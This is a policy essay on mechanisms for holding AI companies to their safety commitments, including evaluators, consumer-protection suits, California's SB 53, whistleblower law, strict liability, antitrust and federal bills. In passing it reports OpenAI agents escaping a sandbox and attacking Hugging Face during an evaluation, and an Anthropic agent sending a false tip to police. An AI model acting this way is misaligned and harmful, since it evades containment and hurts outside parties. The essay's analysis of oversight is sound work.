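An evaluator based permanently inside an AI company could follow a model from early training onwards. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI companies to accept such evaluators as the first of three steps, followed by common safety standards among democracies and then global coordination. At a conference in San Francisco on 15 September, he said that Anthropic had committed to independent evaluators and would discuss the other steps with the rest of the industry.

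The Guardian's account of the speech, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), gives no name, number or start date for the evaluators. It also omits whether they could publish without Anthropic's permission or delay a release. Until Anthropic settles these points publicly, its commitment covers only one of the five properties, what the reviewers may see, and only vaguely.

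METR published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 a week after the speech, followed by its two reviews of Anthropic's August report, but Anthropic had been giving METR this kind of access since 2025. The work on METR's list that most resembles embedded evaluation is the three-week exercise of March 2026, six months before the promise. Anthropic has until 31 December to hire the external auditor it promised at the White House, though the auditor might not work inside the company.

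An evaluator embedded with the engineers will learn trade secrets every day, so the company will want more control over what the evaluator publishes. Members of Axon's board accepted such control when they signed their agreements, and the arrangement worked well until the company stopped consulting them. An embedded evaluator may also start to see problems from the engineers' side. Short postings would help with that, as would a rule that someone other than the company picks the evaluator.

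International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have discussed creating an industry-wide safety organization with common standards. If that organization assigned evaluators, no company could choose a lenient one for itself, though the three companies would presumably still fund the organization and help write its rules.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

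Evaluators also need employees who will answer their questions. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Early reports suggested that some sensitive material had reached an outside AI-safety organization, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

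On 9 October OpenAI wrote that it had parted ways with the three after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". It did not say which information it meant.

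Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI while METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details. He also said that "talking to METR" was his job (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the three fired researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

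Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they acted within "the working norms of the time". They worry that former colleagues will now be afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts, because nobody knows what is allowed. They also urge OpenAI to keep its promise to let third-party safety monitors into the company.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still send it something that company rules forbid. OpenAI has good reason to protect its secrets, and even a careful evaluator can be attacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to publicly available models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the rules that OpenAI calls clear were apparently unclear to three people who worked on safety there, at least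 one of whom dealt with outside evaluators as part of his job. An outsider can't tell who is right without seeing the policies and the messages.

The dismissals may discourage cooperation even if OpenAI is right. An engineer who has read Korbak's account will probably consult a lawyer before answering METR's next question, and may say less. METR's relationship with OpenAI has survived so far. On 22 October METR published the results of its three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, though some or all of that work may predate the dismissals.

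The researchers addressed their letter to the three groups that oversee safety at OpenAI, including its Safety and Security Committee. Those groups can compare the messages with the policy more easily than outsiders can. They could also ask OpenAI to publish a rule on what employees may tell an evaluator, which would help whoever takes over as METR's contact.

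## Which legal and financial arrangements make a broken promise costly?

Prosecutors, shareholders, patent owners and injured third parties can sometimes take a company to court or get it fined, while ethics boards and evaluators can embarrass it but can't do either. Their effect depends on how much a breach costs the company and whether it can get out of the arrangement before it has to pay. So far, most arrangements covering AI companies have been cheap to break or easy to change.

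### When a false promise breaks the law

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in American commerce. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the act, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. A company that promises never to store conversations and then stores them has broken the law, even though it made the promise voluntarily.

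The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order against the company, and can then seek a penalty of up to $53,088 (in 2025) for each breach. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

A company that openly withdraws a promise usually escapes penalty, because it hasn't misled anyone. Google published its new AI principles in February 2025, so anyone who bought a Google product the next day could have seen that they no longer ruled out weapons. The FTC has objected when a company applies a withdrawal retroactively. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading course, promised not to share its customers' personal information, rented it to marketers anyway, and then rewrote its policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC called the retroactive change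 unfair and made the company give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. Those customers had handed over their data because of the promise, whereas customers rarely give up anything comparable in return for a promise not to build a weapon.

State attorneys general have similar powers, and California's extend beyond claims about a product's quality. In 1998 an activist, Marc Kasky, sued Nike in California over its claims about conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2002 that such claims could count as advertising. Nike later settled for $1.5 million.

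In a much larger case of this kind, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and what he says were at least 80 incidents in all. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), OpenAI told the public that it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. Bonta argues that this violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. He also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", as quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). He still has to prove these claims, and OpenAI may reply that its policies described aims rather than guarantees.

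Other officials are using the same kind of law. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June on ten counts, including deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, and is asking for up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). That case is about ChatGPT's effect on its users, and the Florida Attorney General's Office says OpenAI misled them by "falsely assuring users it was safe". Alabama opened a consumer-protection investigation after the Hugging Face attack (Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026)). In October, Duball described reports that the FTC was likely to step up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). None of these efforts is known to have led to a penalty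 yet.

California's law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but a court can count every misleading message separately, so the total could become large. In 2022 an appeals court there upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. In August 2026 Meta agreed to a $17 billion settlement with a coalition of attorneys general over social media's harm to children that includes an independent auditor.

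A company can't opt out of consumer law, but it can avoid much of the legal risk by promising less. A lawyer who has read Bonta's complaint will probably advise a client to publish "goals" and "aims" instead of commitments. Strict enforcement may therefore lead companies to make fewer but more reliable promises.

### Who controls the board

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The people this purpose is meant to benefit can't sue if the directors neglect them. Under Delaware law only shareholders can, and they must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

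In 2023 Anthropic added a second arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, so in principle the trust could punish managers severely for breaking a promise. But Anthropic included what it calls a failsafe, which lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees have appointed directors, but there is no public record of them overruling the company. In February 2026 they didn't prevent it from removing its commitment to pause, though they may well have agreed with the change.

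Such powers can be hard to use, as OpenAI's experience shows. In November 2023 its non-profit board, which had full legal control of the company, dismissed Altman for not being candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board could not run the company without them, and Altman was back within five days.

State officials have since imposed some conditions on OpenAI. The company began as a charity, so it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. They did so in October 2025, after OpenAI agreed that the non-profit would keep the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the non-profit reviews the safety and security of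 each model and can stop a release. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes this review as part of a binding agreement with Bonta.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California Attorney General Rob Bonta is a stronger commitment device than Anthropic's trust, because OpenAI's shareholders can't vote to remove it. But it relies on an attorney general who has many other duties. In May 2026 the Economic Security Project, a member of a coalition that monitors OpenAI, urged Bonta to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sold shares to the public. The agreement also didn't prevent the Hugging Face attack, which involved a research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release. When Bonta announced his lawsuit, he mentioned the company's policies and public statements, but not a breach of the agreement.

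### Licences that forbid a use

The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, owns important American patents on CRISPR, a method of editing genes, and has used them to restrict what licensees can do. When it licensed CRISPR to the seed company Monsanto for farming in 2016, it barred Monsanto from creating gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population. Nor could Monsanto create sterile seeds that would force farmers to buy new ones each year, or modify tobacco for commercial products. Broad's licensing terms also rule out editing human embryos for reproduction.

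A company that breaks these terms can lose its licence. If it carries on, Broad can sue it for patent infringement, and a court can order it to stop and award up to three times the damages. That could ruin a company whose products all depend on CRISPR. Broad is not known to have sued a licensee over the excluded uses, perhaps because nobody has found them profitable enough to try.

Broad can change its licence terms, and the limits end when the patents expire, mostly in the 2030s. Patents also apply country by country, and the University of California and its partners own competing CRISPR patents. Because Broad doesn't require academic researchers to take a licence, its terms restrain companies more than the lone scientist many people worry about.

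AI developers can put similar terms in the licences for models that people download, but these are harder to enforce. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on one of the models. Meta called the use unauthorized, but it couldn't take the model back. Meta was also free to waive the ban, and within days it announced an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors.

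### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes some voluntary promises enforceable. It covers "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they will manage catastrophic risks. The law defines such a risk as a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (ETO AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

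Under California's SB 53, a developer that violates its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The same maximum applies to hiding a serious incident or publishing a false statement. The law doesn't set how careful a company must be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach as a way to gather evidence while officials are still learning what works. The state can sue a company that ignores a pause commitment in its framework, but the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic publicly removed its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, which the law allows.

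Lawmakers weakened the bill before they passed it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also dropped the requirement that developers publish their assessments of the models they use internally, though the state still receives confidential summaries.

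The Hugging Face attack exposed another gap. California's SB 53 requires developers to tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition mostly covers incidents that injure or kill people, or cause catastrophic harm. It also excludes deceptive behaviour by a model during a safety evaluation, and OpenAI was running such an evaluation (KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). At a hearing on 10 August an official said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed a stricter bill in 2024, have since called for a stronger SB 53.

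California is not known to have collected a penalty under SB 53. Bonta said in September that the state was working to hold AI companies accountable under the law, but he cited only the older laws when he announced the OpenAI lawsuit.

New York and Illinois have passed related laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet.

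The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful AI models to assess and reduce serious risks. Signing the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is the simplest way for them to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still applies to a company that leaves the code. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have fined one yet.

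### A $1 million fine and a $200 million contract

Suppose a company's framework requires it to hold back a model until it has better safeguards, and the delay would lose it a contract on which it expects a $60 million profit. If it releases the model anyway and California fines it $1 million for one violation, it is still $59 million better off than if it had waited.

The table shows how many violations, each penalized at the maximum, a regulator would have to prove to wipe out the $60 million. The last column assumes only a 25% chance that the regulator discovers the breach. The European figure is for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, for which the maximum penalty is $600 million.

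| Law | Maximum penalty | Violations needed if discovery is certain | Violations needed at a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million each | 61 | 241 |
| SB 53 before the penalty was cut | $10 million each | 7 | 25 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million each | 21 | 81 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover | 1 | 1 |

Only the European penalty grows with the company, and it would deter this breach if the chance of a fine was above 10%. A fixed penalty matters less as the company grows.

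A regulator can hurt a company in ways other than fines. Customers might leave after an official finding that it ignored its own safety rules. A judge in Bonta's lawsuit could also order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which might cost far more than $1 million. The order barring NSO from targeting WhatsApp threatened NSO's business more than the reduced damages did. But a company that has already decided to take the contract can estimate SB 53's maximum penalty in advance and treat it as an expense.

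### Employees who report a breach

A larger fine has little effect if the regulator doesn't learn of the breach, so SB 53 also protects some employees who report violations. Developers may not use contracts or policies to stop covered employees from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger, and may not punish them for it (California Legislature). Employees can also report to a manager, or to a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must give them a way to report anonymously inside the company.

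The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The legislature removed contractors from it. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who works on advertising and sees a dangerous test result may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct and so may not help if the test was dangerous but legal.

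Under SB 53, covered employees can sue an employer that retaliates against them, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. But they can win only a court order and their lawyers' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). A judge might order the company to take back a dismissed researcher, but the researcher would get no compensation for a ruined career, and the company would pay little for retaliating.

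SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR, the people safety researchers may be most likely to talk to. The law therefore probably would not have protected Tomek Korbak, METR's contact at OpenAI, from dismissal even if he had been reporting a catastrophic danger to METR.

American financial law is more generous to whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays them between 10% and 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, and some have received tens of millions of dollars. Copying the scheme in California would achieve little at current penalties, because 10% of a $1 million fine is $100,000, which a senior AI researcher might earn in a few weeks.

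### Making companies pay for accidents

All these arrangements depend on what a company has promised or what regulators require. *Strict liability* would instead make a developer pay for harm its models cause, even if it had been careful and had promised nothing. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) compares this with the rule in many places that a tiger's owner must pay for any injuries it causes, however careful the owner was. Kahn wrote it in October, after Anthropic revealed that one of its agents had tried to complete visa applications and sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police.

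The main argument for strict liability is that victims usually can't find out what an AI company did wrong. Under ordinary negligence law, a company such as Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI had been careless, and most of the evidence is in OpenAI's files. Under strict liability, it would only have to show that OpenAI's models caused the damage. The developer also knows more than anyone else about how to prevent accidents, and would save money by preventing them. It couldn't escape liability by weakening its framework, because the damages it owed would depend on the harm.

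Kahn lists three drawbacks. The first is that strict liability might not work, partly because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $50 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $5 billion, because bankruptcy limits what it would pay. It therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $5 billion a year on prevention, even if spending $40 billion would remove the risk.

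In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award large punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic, and that developers be required to carry insurance. Insurers would have their own reason to inspect developers' safeguards. But American courts rarely let punitive damages exceed nine times the compensation, the multiple to which a judge reduced NSO's penalty. If a near miss caused $1 million in damage, the developer might pay $10 million in total, however close it had come to disaster. Congress or the states would probably have to change that limit for Weil's proposal to work.

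Strict liability might also lead companies to stop releasing open models, because they can't monitor or recall a model that people have downloaded but would have to pay for any harm strangers did with it. It could push AI companies into their customers' businesses too. A developer that has to pay when a hospital misuses its model may prefer to sell medical services itself, so that it can control the use and keep the profit. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by limiting strict liability to what a model does that nobody intended and leaving deliberate misuse to ordinary law.

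### Promises that competitors make together

Unlike strict liability, which would apply to every developer, a promise to slow down applies only to the companies that make it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that experts think no company can credibly slow down alone. The companies could promise each other to slow down, but that may be illegal.

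The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic can decide by itself to delay a model, but if it agrees with OpenAI that both will delay, their customers lose a better product that competition would have given them. A court might compare the deal to two oil companies agreeing to pump less. Customers can sue for three times what they lost.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court ruled that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that an industry could not exempt itself by calling competition unsafe.

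On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press. Their case is difficult. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough without facts suggesting an actual agreement, and several executives can say the same thing in public because they all believe it. Private messages between the companies could supply such facts. Lawyers may now discourage the companies from holding the meetings where they would work out a useful promise.

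Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, depending on what the companies discuss. An agreement to stop training for six months directly restricts what people can buy, while sharing a way to detect a hidden flaw in a model does not.

Six days after the subscribers sued, Bonta and other attorneys general wrote to Congress asking for AI regulation, with safeguards so that new rules would not "provide cover for companies to evade their obligations" under antitrust law. Their concern is reasonable, since a joint slowdown would also protect the largest companies from new competitors. A waiver could address it by covering only specified risks, letting officials attend the talks and expiring after a year or two.

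The companies' September pledge at the White House carries less antitrust risk, because it doesn't restrict what they sell. President Trump's signature wouldn't protect them if they agreed to such restrictions. In a 1940 case about oil prices, the Supreme Court held that informal encouragement from officials gives companies no immunity. But competitors can generally lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The employees who asked Washington for help therefore took less legal risk than if they had asked their employers to agree on a slowdown.

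### The bills before Congress

A federal law could limit every developer without any agreement among them. House committees passed eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 4 December Congress had three serious proposals on the most advanced models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

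Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A company's promise not to release a dangerous model would matter much less under that bill, because the company would no longer make the final decision.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then a discussion draft, but they have not formally introduced the bill. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The regulator could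 also require a company to set and "adhere to" limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, which would turn something like Anthropic's old promise to pause into a legal duty.

The three proposals also leave stronger state laws in place, which lawmakers were less willing to do earlier in the year. The original FRONTIER Act, from July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). A Senate draft in September included a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, but it also overrode state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would suspend state laws on developing AI models for three years (Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*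 (2026)). If Congress passed that draft without strong federal rules, it could remove one of the few legal requirements that companies follow their own frameworks.

The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, and the revised FRONTIER Act has lost the formal support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if the new Congress passed the act on its first day, those measures would not apply until July 2028.
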